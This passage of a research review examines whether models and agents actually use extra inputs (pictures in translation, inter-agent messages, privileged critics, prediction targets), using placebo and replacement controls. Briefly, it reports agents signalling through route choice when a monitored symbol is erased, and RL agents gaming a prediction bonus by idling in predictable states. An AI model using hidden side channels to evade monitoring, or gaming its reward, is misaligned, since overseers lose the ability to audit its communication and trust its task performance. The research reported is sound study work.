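Wu and colleagues suggest that the model relies on pictures early in training, when ResNet-50 already produces meaningful features and the text encoder still produces random ones. The pictures would have played a useful part in training if they left the finished model better than noise would have. The gate's early values cannot establish this, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so a gate with small random parameters starts half open whether or not the picture is useful. The average difference between training with pictures and training with noise is 0.07 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, so noise provided most of whatever benefit the early pictures did.

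### The same design with words missing

Wu and colleagues then hid the words most likely to describe something visible. They chose these words crudely, taking every word that occurs more than 30 times in Multi30K except for function words such as "the". This removed about 45% of the text. On the 2016 German test, the results in BLEU were:

| Model | No picture | Noise | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
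| Text only | 11.39 | – | – |
| Gated design | – | 11.40 | 14.79 |
| Design that looks up photographs | – | 12.08 | 16.67 |

Weight decay brought the text-only model only to 11.66, so regularisation explains little of the gain here and the content of the pictures explains most of it. The design that ignored pictures when the captions were complete could learn to use them when the captions were incomplete. It had failed to use them earlier because of the task and the data, not because it couldn't combine pictures with text.

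The average gate value was 0.047 with real pictures and 0.032 with noise, although the noise gave almost no benefit. A gate can therefore be open even when the input is not useful, but a gate value of 10⁻²¹ does show that the model ignores the input.

In *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT*, Gain, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) added pictures to a strong translator already trained on large amounts of text, for translation from English into Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. The pictures were redundant for clean sentences. When the experimenters introduced errors into the text, the models with pictures did slightly better than text-only models even when the pictures were random, so the improvement did not depend on relevant pictures. Gain and colleagues also describe similar results for translators that receive neighbouring sentences as context. Setting the weight of that context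 to zero during testing did little harm, and using random context in both training and testing improved the results.

### Current vision-language models

In *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 344 English test sentences into three groups and had the model Qwen3.5-9B translate them into Chinese with and without a picture. Adding the picture lowered BLEU from 46.24 to 45.65 for unambiguous sentences and raised it from 42.88 to 43.27 for sentences with an ambiguous word that the rest of the sentence resolved. BLEU rose from 31.19 to 35.73 when only the picture could resolve the ambiguous word. One sentence in this last group says that "the dummies" need cleaning. The model translated "dummies" as mannequins without the picture and correctly as babies' dummies with it.

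Removing the picture in this test is unlikely to create an off-distribution input, because such models also learn from text without pictures. The picture raised the average over all 344 sentences by only 1.4 points, but its effect depended strongly on the sentence and also on the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, gained only 0.35 points on the sentences that needed the picture.

Pictures still add little when the text is clear. In *ImgMT*, Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026) gave four models the text of diagrams, maps and infographics, with and without the graphic. The graphic changed three models' scores by less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the fourth's by 2.8. Most of the text was names and short labels. *CaMMT* is a set of more than 5,800 pictures with culture-specific captions. In contrast to the *ImgMT* results, five vision-language models generally translated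 these captions better when they could see the picture.

*VIDA* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement test similar to Elliott's on sentences chosen because they need the picture. The set contains 2,500 English sentences with Chinese translations, and a separate language model judges whether a translation resolves each ambiguous expression. Qwen3.5-27B resolved every such expression in 46.5% of test sentences with the right picture, 38.1% with no picture and 36.1% with a random one. The model therefore clearly uses the picture, but even with the right one it failed on more than half of the sentences. Its successes without a picture were presumably cases where the more likely meaning was correct. Random pictures were only slightly worse than none, and *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (2025) found no difference between the two in a system for live interpreting.

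Further training can raise a model's BLEU score while making it use the picture less. *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation with Metric-based Loss Weighting* (Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured picture use with CoMMuTE, a test of 155 ambiguous English sentences, each with two pictures and two translations. For each picture, the model has to give the higher probability to the translation that fits. A model that ignores the pictures prefers the same translation both times and so scores exactly 50%. For Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, further training on the German part of Multi30K raised the BLEU score from 34.8 to 39.0 but lowered CoMMuTE accuracy for German from 75.3% to 69.3%. For French and Czech, both measures rose, with French accuracy going from 75.0% to 83.1%.

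Mąka and colleagues suspect that German is so close to English that the model learns to translate without the picture, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the German examples taught the model that it could ignore the pictures, because, according to Elliott, the German translators of Multi30K did not see the photographs, while the French translators did. Mąka and colleagues also tried a training method that gives extra weight to words whose probability rises when the model is given the right picture. Compared with ordinary training, this method raised German accuracy by eight points, to 77.2%, but lowered BLEU by about half a point, to 38.4.

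## Messages between agents trained together

In machine translation, the photographs stay the same throughout training, but when agents train together and can send each other messages, each agent's extra input comes from another agent that is still learning. Researchers often infer use from benefit in this setting, concluding that agents communicate if their team earns more reward with a message channel than without one.

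The agents usually choose each message from a small set of symbols. The symbols have no meaning at first, and sending them carries no penalty and doesn't directly affect the task. Reinforcement learning gradually changes which symbols an agent sends and how it responds to those it receives, and a shared code may develop. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a simple example called a referential game. One agent sees two pictures and knows which is the target. The other sees the same pictures in random order and has to pick the target using only the first agent's message, so a team that beats chance must be communicating. In more complex tasks, where agents also move around, open doors or fight, a team can earn more reward just by acting better, without communicating.

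### From higher reward to communication

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) state the inference from benefit to use in its strongest form, although most of their paper warns against other measures. They write that if adding a communication channel increases reward, "then the agents are making some use of that channel". They count a higher reward as sufficient evidence that messages are informative and change the behaviour of the agents that receive them. They don't count it as necessary evidence, because agents may earn the same reward by settling on a convention without messages. To measure the increase, they recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel.

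Later work relied on this advice. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained each agent to compress what it saw into a message from which a decoder could reconstruct the image features. In one of their tasks, RedBlueDoors, two agents on a grid earn a reward only if they open a red door before a blue one. The average reward was 0.123 without a communication channel and 0.984 with the compressed messages. Citing Lowe and colleagues, they present the increase in reward as their measure of whether messages influence behaviour. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also measure this influence by how much reward a team gains when communication is switched on.

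### Informative messages with almost no effect

Lowe and colleagues say that an agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages are statistically dependent on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if at least one message from another agent makes it behave differently than a message of zeros would. Positive signaling therefore means that messages contain information, but only positive listening means that an agent uses the messages it receives.

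The experiment used simple two-agent games. Both agents choose an action at the same time, and a payoff table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. Their interests overlap only partly. Before acting, each agent sends one symbol to the other. Both can see both agents' payoffs. In the smallest games (2×2), each agent has two actions and four symbols to choose from.

When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs for each round, which made the other agent's action harder to predict. Now the agents seemed to announce their actions in advance. The evidence was a measure called speaker consistency:

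SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which an agent sends message m and then takes action a itself. The measure is zero if messages and actions are independent, and with two actions it can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. In 2×2 games it averaged 0.202, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen messages.

Speaker consistency doesn't involve the listener at all. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the *causal influence of communication*. In each test game they hold the payoffs fixed, try every possible message m, and read off the probability π₁(a | o₁, m) that the listener takes action a, where o₁ is what the listener observes. They combine this with the probability π₂(m | o₂) that the speaker sends m:

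p(a, m) = π₁(a | o₁, m) × π₂(m | o₂)

CIC = average over games of Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The formula resembles speaker consistency, but a is now the listener's action, and the experimenter sets the message. Calculating the value within each game also matters. Suppose a listener always plays the best reply to an announced action. The best reply depends on the payoffs, so over many random games each message is paired with each action equally often. A measure that pools the games, such as the older instantaneous coordination, would then be zero despite perfect listening.

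By this formula, causal influence is zero when no message changes the listener's probabilities. The values that Lowe and colleagues report have a higher floor:

| Game | Average influence | Floor | Games within 2% of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.408 | 1.386 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 1.797 | 1.792 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

The floors are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols, so the calculation apparently added a constant. If so, only the excess over the floor measures influence. In 2×2 games the excess is 0.022, about 3% of the largest possible value. The listeners may still have used some messages. If the whole excess came from the 10.7% of games further from the floor, it would average about 0.2 in those games. In the larger games there was almost no influence.

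### Why the messages were informative

If the listeners hardly responded, the speakers had little reason to learn a code. Lowe and colleagues therefore trained new agents and replaced their messages with random symbols before delivery, in both training and testing. The messages these agents tried to send were just as consistent with their actions as before. The table gives speaker consistency for this and two other variants.

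| Training | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The network's design caused this. Each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message, followed by a separate linear output for each. A linear output can pick the right action only if the last shared layer already separates situations by the action they call for. The message output reads the same layer, so it tends to divide situations along similar lines, even if its own parameters are random. With separate networks for actions and messages, the relationship nearly disappeared, though some of it remained in 4×4 games. Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern when they used another learning algorithm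 and let the agents remember the previous five rounds.

These announcements were redundant, although even an accidental announcement could have helped the listener. Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict an opponent's action with and without its message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, because both agents could see the payoffs, and the action was about as predictable from those alone.

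The size of the listeners' parameters would not have revealed that the listeners weren't using the messages, because the parameters connecting the message to the rest of the network were about as large overall as those for the payoffs. The number of messages sent can also mislead. In *MUTE* (2026), agents that could send an empty message still sent real ones nearly 100% of the time. With a method for unlearning unnecessary messages, teams sent far fewer and kept competitive win rates. *MUTE* attributes the excess messages to the team's shared, delayed reward, which gives an agent little indication of which message it could have omitted.

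Lowe and colleagues found informative messages that listeners hardly used. They did not find a channel that raised reward without being used, although their experiment is sometimes taken to show this. In 2×2 games, agents that received real messages earned 1.43 and agents that trained with random symbols earned 1.42. The other games gave 1.63 against 1.60 and 1.12 against 1.13, and all three differences are well within measurement error. The random symbols are a placebo input, so the training part and the use part add up to about zero. The benefit and the placebo gain are unknown because Lowe and colleagues trained no agents without a channel.

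### Controls for the reward gain

Lazaridou and Baroni warn that a communication channel adds capacity to the network, which might help agents learn even if they never communicate. They credit this point to Lowe and colleagues, who instead warn that trained agents may fail on blank messages simply because blanks are unfamiliar. The concern about capacity applies to the comparison that Lowe and colleagues recommend, with agents that have no channel, because those agents normally have smaller networks.

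A convincing test would therefore compare the team with two others, one with no channel but as many parameters, and one with a channel that delivers random symbols in both training and testing. All three need the same training objectives apart from the messages. Each agent should also receive different random symbols, because agents can benefit from a shared one. Suppose that two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same event, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. If both see the same random symbol, they can treat it as a coin toss and always meet. Their reward rises because they use the symbol, although neither has told the other anything.

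Lin and colleagues ran neither control, but some of their other comparisons offer some evidence that agents used the messages. In one task, a referential game, each agent has to name the kind of object in a picture that only the other agent sees. The average reward rose from 0.082 to 0.348, and only messages could have supplied the missing information. The evidence is weaker in RedBlueDoors, because one agent can open both doors alone. Agents that learned their messages from reward earned only 0.174 there, barely more than agents without a channel, so having a channel was not enough to raise the reward much.

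The remaining alternative is that learning to compress images improved the agents' vision. Lin and colleagues also tested agents that kept this compression objective but learned from reward which symbols to send. In RedBlueDoors, these agents did worse than agents that sent the compressed messages directly, which suggests that the messages mattered. In FindGoal, where three agents search a grid for the same goal, the two groups did about equally well. The agents that sent compressed messages directly needed 103.5 steps on average, against 169.0 without a channel, and some of that gain could have come from better vision. Lin and colleagues found that agents acted more decisively once a teammate had reached the goal or opened the red door, but they did not replace any messages to test whether the messages were the cause.

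None of these studies tested a reward gain against both controls, and none found a channel that raises a team's reward even though replacing the messages in the trained agents does not lower that reward. The objection to the reward inference is therefore still possible but unconfirmed.

A channel can also help for reasons other than the content of messages between agents. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that conveyed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of the symbols they sent. Shuffling the symbols would not have revealed this. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, studied agents that chose both a symbol and one of two routes for sending it. When the experimenters erased the symbol, the receiver still picked the right one of four targets 38.8% of the time from the route alone, against 25% by guessing.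 In *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026), pairs of simulated agents evolved to survive a predator and could hear their own calls as well as their partner's. All of them scored a perfect 1.0 when the channel worked normally. When the experimenters stopped agents from hearing themselves, the score fell to 0.40 for those that called while under threat, but only to 0.90 for another group. The first group was using the channel partly to regulate its own behaviour, so its high score does not measure how much the agents told each other.

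### Teams that use their messages

Replacing messages does sometimes show that trained agents rely heavily on them. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) studies pairs in which only one agent has the information that the other needs. In one task, an agent moves around a 4×4 grid and has to dig up a reward that it can't see. A stationary agent sees the reward's location but earns nothing for revealing it, so training on reward alone gives it no reason to send useful messages.

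Yoshida and Taniguchi instead trained the agents to choose symbols from which they could jointly reconstruct their observations. These teams outperformed both teams without a channel and teams that learned their messages from reward. Replacing the trained agents' messages with random ones or zeros significantly lowered performance. Either replacement can itself disrupt the agents, but the improvement over teams without a channel suggests that they also used the messages. Lin and colleagues' training method is a special case of this one, which makes it more plausible that their agents used messages too.

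*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) provides a clearer case, in which a sender sees a digit and a receiver must choose an action that depends on whether the digit is odd or even. In six runs with 100,000 decisions each, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true messages, 50.3% with shuffled messages and 50.0% with none. Guessing would give 50%. The receiver has no other information about the digit, so the benefit and the use are both about 50 percentage points.

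The channel did not help the agents in earlier versions of the game. In the first version, the same pair of actions earned the most reward for odd and even digits, so both agents always chose those actions and the messages conveyed nothing. Liu changed the payoffs so that odd and even digits called for different actions, but the receiver still performed at chance after 79 training updates. A run with 12,500 updates succeeded. Agents that are able to learn a code can thus leave a channel unused because the task doesn't require communication or because they have had too little training.

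The effect can also be much smaller. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an experiment that changed one message after a misunderstanding between two agents. The receiver judged its partner's state 7.5 percentage points more accurately with the real message than with silence, and 7.9 points more accurately than with a symbol from another episode. The effect was positive in all ten training runs but ranged from 0.4 to 18.9 points. The substituted symbols were as frequent as the real ones, so the difference came from what the message conveyed about the current episode.

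These results fit the pattern in machine translation, where pictures mattered most when the text lacked something. The receiver in Liu's game could learn about the digit only from the message, while the agents in the payoff games could already see almost everything a message might contain.

### Training with messages and acting without them

Messages might also help agents learn and then become unnecessary. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) comes close to testing this. Its agents jointly control a simulated robot, each moving some of its joints. They learn a world model, which is a simulator built from experience, and then train mostly inside it. The messages an agent receives contain its teammates' last actions and a summary of the state of their models. In some runs, the agents had these messages while learning the world model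 and training inside it, but never while controlling the robot itself.

| Robot | Agents | Reward with messages | Reward acting without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1574 ± 304 | 1657 ± 162 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2 | 1836 ± 678 | 1491 ± 80 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 2 | 2527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1303 |

The four-agent Ant team scored no lower when it acted without messages. The two-agent Ant team scored 19% lower, a difference within the variation between runs, and the HalfCheetah team scored 61% lower. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs. The HalfCheetah difference is only about twice its standard error, so its size is very uncertain, though the gap was already present halfway through training.

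The two columns also come from separate training runs. Agents that acted without messages collected different experience from the start, which changed both the simulator they learned and their final behavior. The comparison therefore differs from removing messages from one finished policy. Shmueli and Shperberg also did not train any team entirely without messages, so the four-agent Ant result could mean that messages helped only during training or that they never helped.

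## Self-monitoring, prediction and training-only signals in reinforcement learning

In some reinforcement-learning systems, the policy benefits from information without using it. The information goes only to a second network, which scores the policy's actions during training and has no role afterwards. The vision-only robot policy that learned from one with touch likewise benefited from information it never received.

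### A critic that sees more than the policy

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues with its current policy. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step. Training moves the critic's estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

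where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Training also adjusts the actor so that it prefers actions with higher scores. If the scores are wrong, the actor may learn to prefer bad actions.

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, gave the critic the exact position and velocity of every object, which are available from the simulator, and gave the actor only camera images. In one task, where the agent moves a dot to a target, the full state is four numbers, whereas an image contains 30,000. The critic learns much faster from the four numbers, so the actor gets useful scores earlier. Performance improved significantly on the simulated tasks. With varied textures, lighting and camera positions in the simulator, the method also produced policies that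 controlled a real robot arm without training on real-world data.

The benefit can be large. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) simulated a floating robot that steers with eight thrusters, up to four of which could weaken, stop working or jam open. The critic received 16 numbers describing the faults, while the actor received only the robot's motion and its position relative to the goal. With four faulty thrusters, the robot reached the goal and stayed there in 70.2% of attempts. The same kind of actor, trained on the same faults but with a critic that lacked the fault data, succeeded in 4.0%. An actor that received the fault data directly succeeded in 82.4%, so having the data while acting added about 12 points.

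An actor without memory can't work out the faults by comparing its past commands with the robot's motion, but it still reached 66.4% with the better-informed critic. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez conclude that most of the fault tolerance lies in the actor's learned parameters and does not depend on detecting faults during a run. They trained three seeds of each policy. They did not train a critic on a placebo, such as fault data from other runs, so the 66-point benefit is the sum of the placebo gain and the training part. A large placebo gain is unlikely because sixteen extra inputs add little capacity.

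Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain mathematically how such a critic can help. An agent that can't see the full state acts on a summary of what it has observed. *Aliasing* occurs when histories that imply different things about the true state lead to the same summary. A healthy robot and one with a dead thruster may, for example, have the same position and velocity at some moment. A critic that sees only the summary has to give both the same score. Lambrechts and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average error of each kind of critic:

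- with the state: ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift
- without the state: ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

The first three terms come from the limited number of updates, the limited range of functions the critic can represent, and a mismatch between the situations it trains on and those it predicts from. The last term is

ε_alias = 2/(1 − γ) × average of Σₖ γᵏᵐ TV(b̂ₖₘ, bₖₘ)

Here b gives the probability of each true state given the agent's whole history, b̂ gives the probabilities given only the summary, and TV is the total variation distance between them. The critic counts m steps of real reward before it uses its own estimate, and the average is a root mean square over starting points. The term is zero if the summary keeps everything the history reveals about the state.

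A more accurate critic gives a better estimate of how to change the policy. The proof covers linear critics and a fixed way of summarising the history, so it applies only indirectly to neural networks that learn their own summaries. The proof also contains an error term that may grow when the critic sees the state, because the critic's scores then vary for reasons the actor can't observe. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that there is still no detailed theory of world models that learn from extra state information.

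In principle, the best policy is the same with either critic, so Lambrechts and colleagues describe the method's potential benefit as faster learning. A benefit measured after a fixed amount of training, such as the 5,000 updates in the thruster experiment, could shrink if training continued.

A critic can also have the wrong kind of extra information. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) shows that a common design, in which the critic sees the state but not the agent's history, is theoretically flawed. Suppose a robot stands before two doors, only one of which is safe, and a sign marks the safe one. The true state is the same whether or not the robot has read the sign, but the robot is more likely to choose the safe door if it has. A critic that sees only the state gives both cases the same value, so it undervalues reading the sign. Giving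 the critic both the state and the history avoids this bias. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that the critic doesn't need the full state, because any signal that depends on the state can be used instead without biasing the policy's training.

For language models, *Privy to the Foil* (2026) provides evidence against capacity as the explanation. Critics that saw privileged evidence estimated future reward better than ordinary critics as large as the model being trained, even when the critics with the evidence were smaller. Across the two models tested, the smaller critics had an explained variance of 0.655 and 0.632, where 1 is a perfect estimate, compared with 0.446 and 0.564 for the larger ordinary critics. The models trained with the smaller critics were also more accurate.

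### Privileged information in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers. Vapnik and Vashist introduced *learning using privileged information* in 2009 for cases where some information is available only during training. For example, a shop that wants to predict purchases has records of which past customers clicked on a product, but must make each new prediction before the customer clicks.

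The original theory concerned support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary. The *slack* of a training example measures how far it falls on the wrong side. If a teacher could supply the true slack values, the learner would know which examples were hard, and the limit on its error would shrink in proportion to 1/n for n examples instead of 1/√n. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) applied the idea to images and reported better classification after training with object attributes, outlines of object locations or image tags.

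Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, argue that many reported gains don't come from the privileged information. One of the two newer methods they re-examined is *generalized distillation*, in which a teacher model receives the privileged information and a student model without it learns to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities. In a simulated task with 50 input variables, the student reached 95% accuracy with 200 training examples, against 87% for an ordinary model. But the ordinary model improved to 92% with 500 examples and 95% with 2,000, while the student stayed at 95%. In a test with handwritten digits, the student had an advantage after 50 passes through the data, but it disappeared when all the models trained for longer.

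The other method, TRAM, trains a network that receives the privileged information near its output. It then keeps the earlier layers and trains a new output on them without the information. On a simulated task with noisy labels, TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network. Provodin and colleagues replaced the privileged information with zeros, as a placebo, and found identical performance. The whole gain therefore came without the information, and it disappeared with enough training. They note that earlier work using randomly generated features had raised similar doubts about support vector machines.

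They also tried both methods on four real datasets and found no gain. On purchase prediction, an ordinary model scored 63.1 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect ranking gives 100. Both methods scored 62.9, while a model that had the clicks at test time scored 73.2. The clicks were informative, but having them only during training did not help.

Provodin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out gains from other methods or with little data. Privileged information may also help more in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives only a reward, often long after the action that earned it, than in supervised learning, where the examples already include the correct answer. Still, longer training and a placebo would have been useful checks in the thruster experiment too.

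### Signals about the agent itself

An extra input can also describe the agent instead of its surroundings. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* tested this with a simulated animal on a ring. The agent moves left or right or stays still while it looks for food and avoids two predators, and its score is the number of food items eaten per death. Three modules compute signals from the agent's internal state. One estimates confidence and surprise, another predicts the internal state five steps ahead, and the third produces a "felt duration" for each step, which adjusts the discount factor γ during learning.

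In the add-on design, the agent receives the modules' signals as inputs alongside its next observation. Separate training objectives teach it to predict its own internal states, but nothing requires the policy to use the signals. Across 20 seeds, agents with the modules averaged 0.75 after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.74 for agents without them.

The signals hardly changed. In the seed that the paper examines in detail, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002 over 10,000 steps. The discount factor stayed between 0.99009 and 0.99027. A further test shifted the confidence value by 0.5 and measured the change in the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

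KL(p, q) = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after the shift. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. It averaged less than 10⁻⁵, so the probability of any action changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average. The shift was 250 times the signal's standard deviation, so normal variation in the confidence value could hardly have affected behaviour.

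The test may have missed an effect that takes another step to reach the policy, because it re-ran only the final part of the network, which chooses the action. The add-on signals enter earlier, with the next observation. The signal also varied little, which is separate evidence that the agent got little from it. The paper suggests that the signals were redundant because the modules computed them from internal states that the agent already had.

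A redesigned agent depends on the modules more directly. Low confidence makes it explore more during training, surprise triggers communication between parts of the network, and the predicted internal state goes straight to the part that chooses actions. The paper calls this *structural integration*. The table gives the scores after 50,000 steps in a harder environment with noisy observations, poisonous food and predators that change their behaviour.

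| Agent | Parameters | Food per death |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on modules | about 37,400 | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Integrated modules | about 38,400 | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| No modules | about 26,700 | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| No modules, larger network | 38,649 | 1.18 ± 0.40 |

Self-monitoring appears to help only when the integrated agent is compared with the add-on agent. The integrated agent scored 0.18 higher than the add-on agent (p = 0.06). Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation across seeds, was 0.62, which is moderately large. The integrated agent scored only 0.05 higher than an agent with no modules (d = 0.15, p = 0.67) and 0.10 lower than one with no modules and a similar number of parameters.

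The comparison with the add-on agent shows which way of connecting the modules works better, but measuring their benefit requires an agent without them. Compared with that agent, the benefit is close to zero or negative. The add-on agent also scored lower than the agent with no modules, although that difference could be due to chance, so integration may have removed a harm that the modules had caused.

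Self-monitoring may still be useful. The standard error of the difference between the integrated agent and the agent with no modules is about 0.11, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit of 0.2. Most of the improvement over the add-on design came from sending the self-predictions to the policy, which doubled the number of inputs to the policy's final part. The paper proposes random values of the same size as a control for this added capacity, but does not test them.

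### Predicting the next observation

A prediction can also be a training target. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and added a loss that taught them to predict their next observation. The finished agent never receives the target text, so an experimenter cannot remove or replace it at test time and can only compare agents trained with different targets.

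The study registered its predictions publicly before the corresponding runs finished. The training-time scores given earlier came from small batches of games. The next table gives success rates from a larger final test with 140 games in each kind of room. All the agents are versions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and were trained with seed 0.

| Added training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
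|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| Extra updates, no targets | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| True next observations | 68.6% | 65.0% |
| Shuffled observations | 81.4% | 73.6% |
| Random words in the usual format | 87.1% | 71.4% |
| Random tokens without the format | 67.9% | 57.9% |

In familiar rooms, the three placebo targets averaged 78.8%, about ten points more than the true targets. The true targets' benefit of 25.7 points is the sum of a placebo gain of 35.9 points and a training part of −10.2 points. In new rooms, the placebo targets averaged less than three points more than the true targets.

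Chance differences between runs can be larger than ten points, so these results don't show that random words are better targets. Agents trained on true targets with two other seeds scored 57.9% and 52.1% in familiar rooms. With one of those seeds, shuffled targets again did ten points better than true ones, at 67.9%. The study found no benefit from the content of the targets, but the variation between seeds could hide a modest one.

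The extra updates without targets achieved little, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Random noise in the updates did not help. The paper concludes that learning to produce text in the added step acts as a regulariser, as noise may have done in machine translation.

Part of the gain may instead come from compensating for a weakness in GRPO, the basic training method. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. An agent trained without this division and without prediction targets scored 57.9% in a single run, close to the 59.5% average for true targets over three seeds.

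The division by the standard deviation also made predictions harmful as a source of reward. When the agents earned a small bonus for improving their predictions, success fell to 0.7%. Let λ be the size of the bonus, sᵢ the prediction score of attempt i, and s̄ and σ the average and standard deviation of these scores. If every attempt in a group fails and other penalties are negligible, GRPO gives attempt i the weight

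λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

Because λ cancels, even a tiny bonus has its full effect on training. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Removing the division raised success to 52.9%, but the prediction reward still had no measurable benefit over the same training without it.

The results were less stable in a model with 8 billion parameters. With true targets, one seed fell to 0%, another reached 85.0%, and a third was ahead of the other runs at 71.9% before it also fell to 0%. The one seed tried with shuffled targets reached 79.3%, compared with 45.0% without targets. Halving the weight of the true targets prevented the collapse in the seed that had failed first. True content may therefore add a risk of collapse at this model size, but the evidence is only a few runs. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, true targets raised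 success by 3 points with one seed and lowered it by 14 with another, so even the benefit of the added training may be specific to ALFWorld.

### When the information itself helps

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, found a case where the content of an added input mattered and a placebo had no effect. An agent and a random process take turns, in random order, adding binary digits to a number. The agent earns a reward if the final number is divisible by five. It sees every digit, so it could track the remainder, but a small network with memory often fails to learn this from the reward alone.

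Allchin added a channel that shows one symbol at each step. In the informative version, 10% of the symbols are set to reveal the current remainder and the rest are random. Some agents also learned to predict each symbol before it appeared. The scores are fractions of the best achievable success rate.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| No channel | 0.50 |
| Random channel, with prediction loss | 0.50 |
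| Informative channel, no prediction loss | 0.90 |
| Informative channel, with prediction loss | 0.93 |

The observations alone account for 0.40 of the total gain of 0.43. The random channel, a placebo for both the input and the training target, brought no gain. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the first two scores come from only three seeds each. Another five seeds without the channel averaged 0.72. With that baseline, the total gain would be 0.21, with 0.18 from the observations. The prediction loss helped more on sequences of 65 to 128 digits, longer than any in training, where it raised the score from 0.61 to 0.80.

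The content of a training target can matter in this task too. When Allchin trained agents to predict the true remainder, their scores rose by 0.26 for division by five and 0.43 for division by eleven. Scores hardly changed for division by two or three, which agents could already learn from reward. The household agents may have gained nothing from true targets because they could already learn what they needed without them, but neither study tests this explanation.

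The scores in the table come from separately trained agents, so they don't measure how much a finished agent depends on the channel. Allchin tested whether some trained agents use their internal record of the hidden state. In seven agents that had learned the state through an added prediction loss, editing this record changed the action as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. Five other agents learned from reward alone to make a sequence end in 101. Probes could read the hidden state from all five networks, but in two of them, editing that record had no more effect than a random edit.

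## Latent and blank tokens in reasoning models

A language model can also produce extra input for itself, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Many models use this to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Latent and blank tokens are intermediate tokens that contain no readable steps. Latent tokens are vectors (lists of numbers) that the model feeds back to itself without turning them into words. Blank tokens are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, that give the model more computation before it answers. Both can raise accuracy, and several experiments have tested whether the models depend on what the tokens contain.

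### How latent visual tokens work

Vision-language models often fail on questions about small details or spatial relations, which are hard to put into words. Some systems let the model call a tool that crops and enlarges the picture. Latent visual reasoning keeps the intermediate step inside the model. After the model generates a start marker, it stops producing words. The output of its last layer, which would normally determine the next word, becomes its next input. After a fixed number of steps, often 6 to 12, an end marker returns the model to ordinary text, and it writes its answer.

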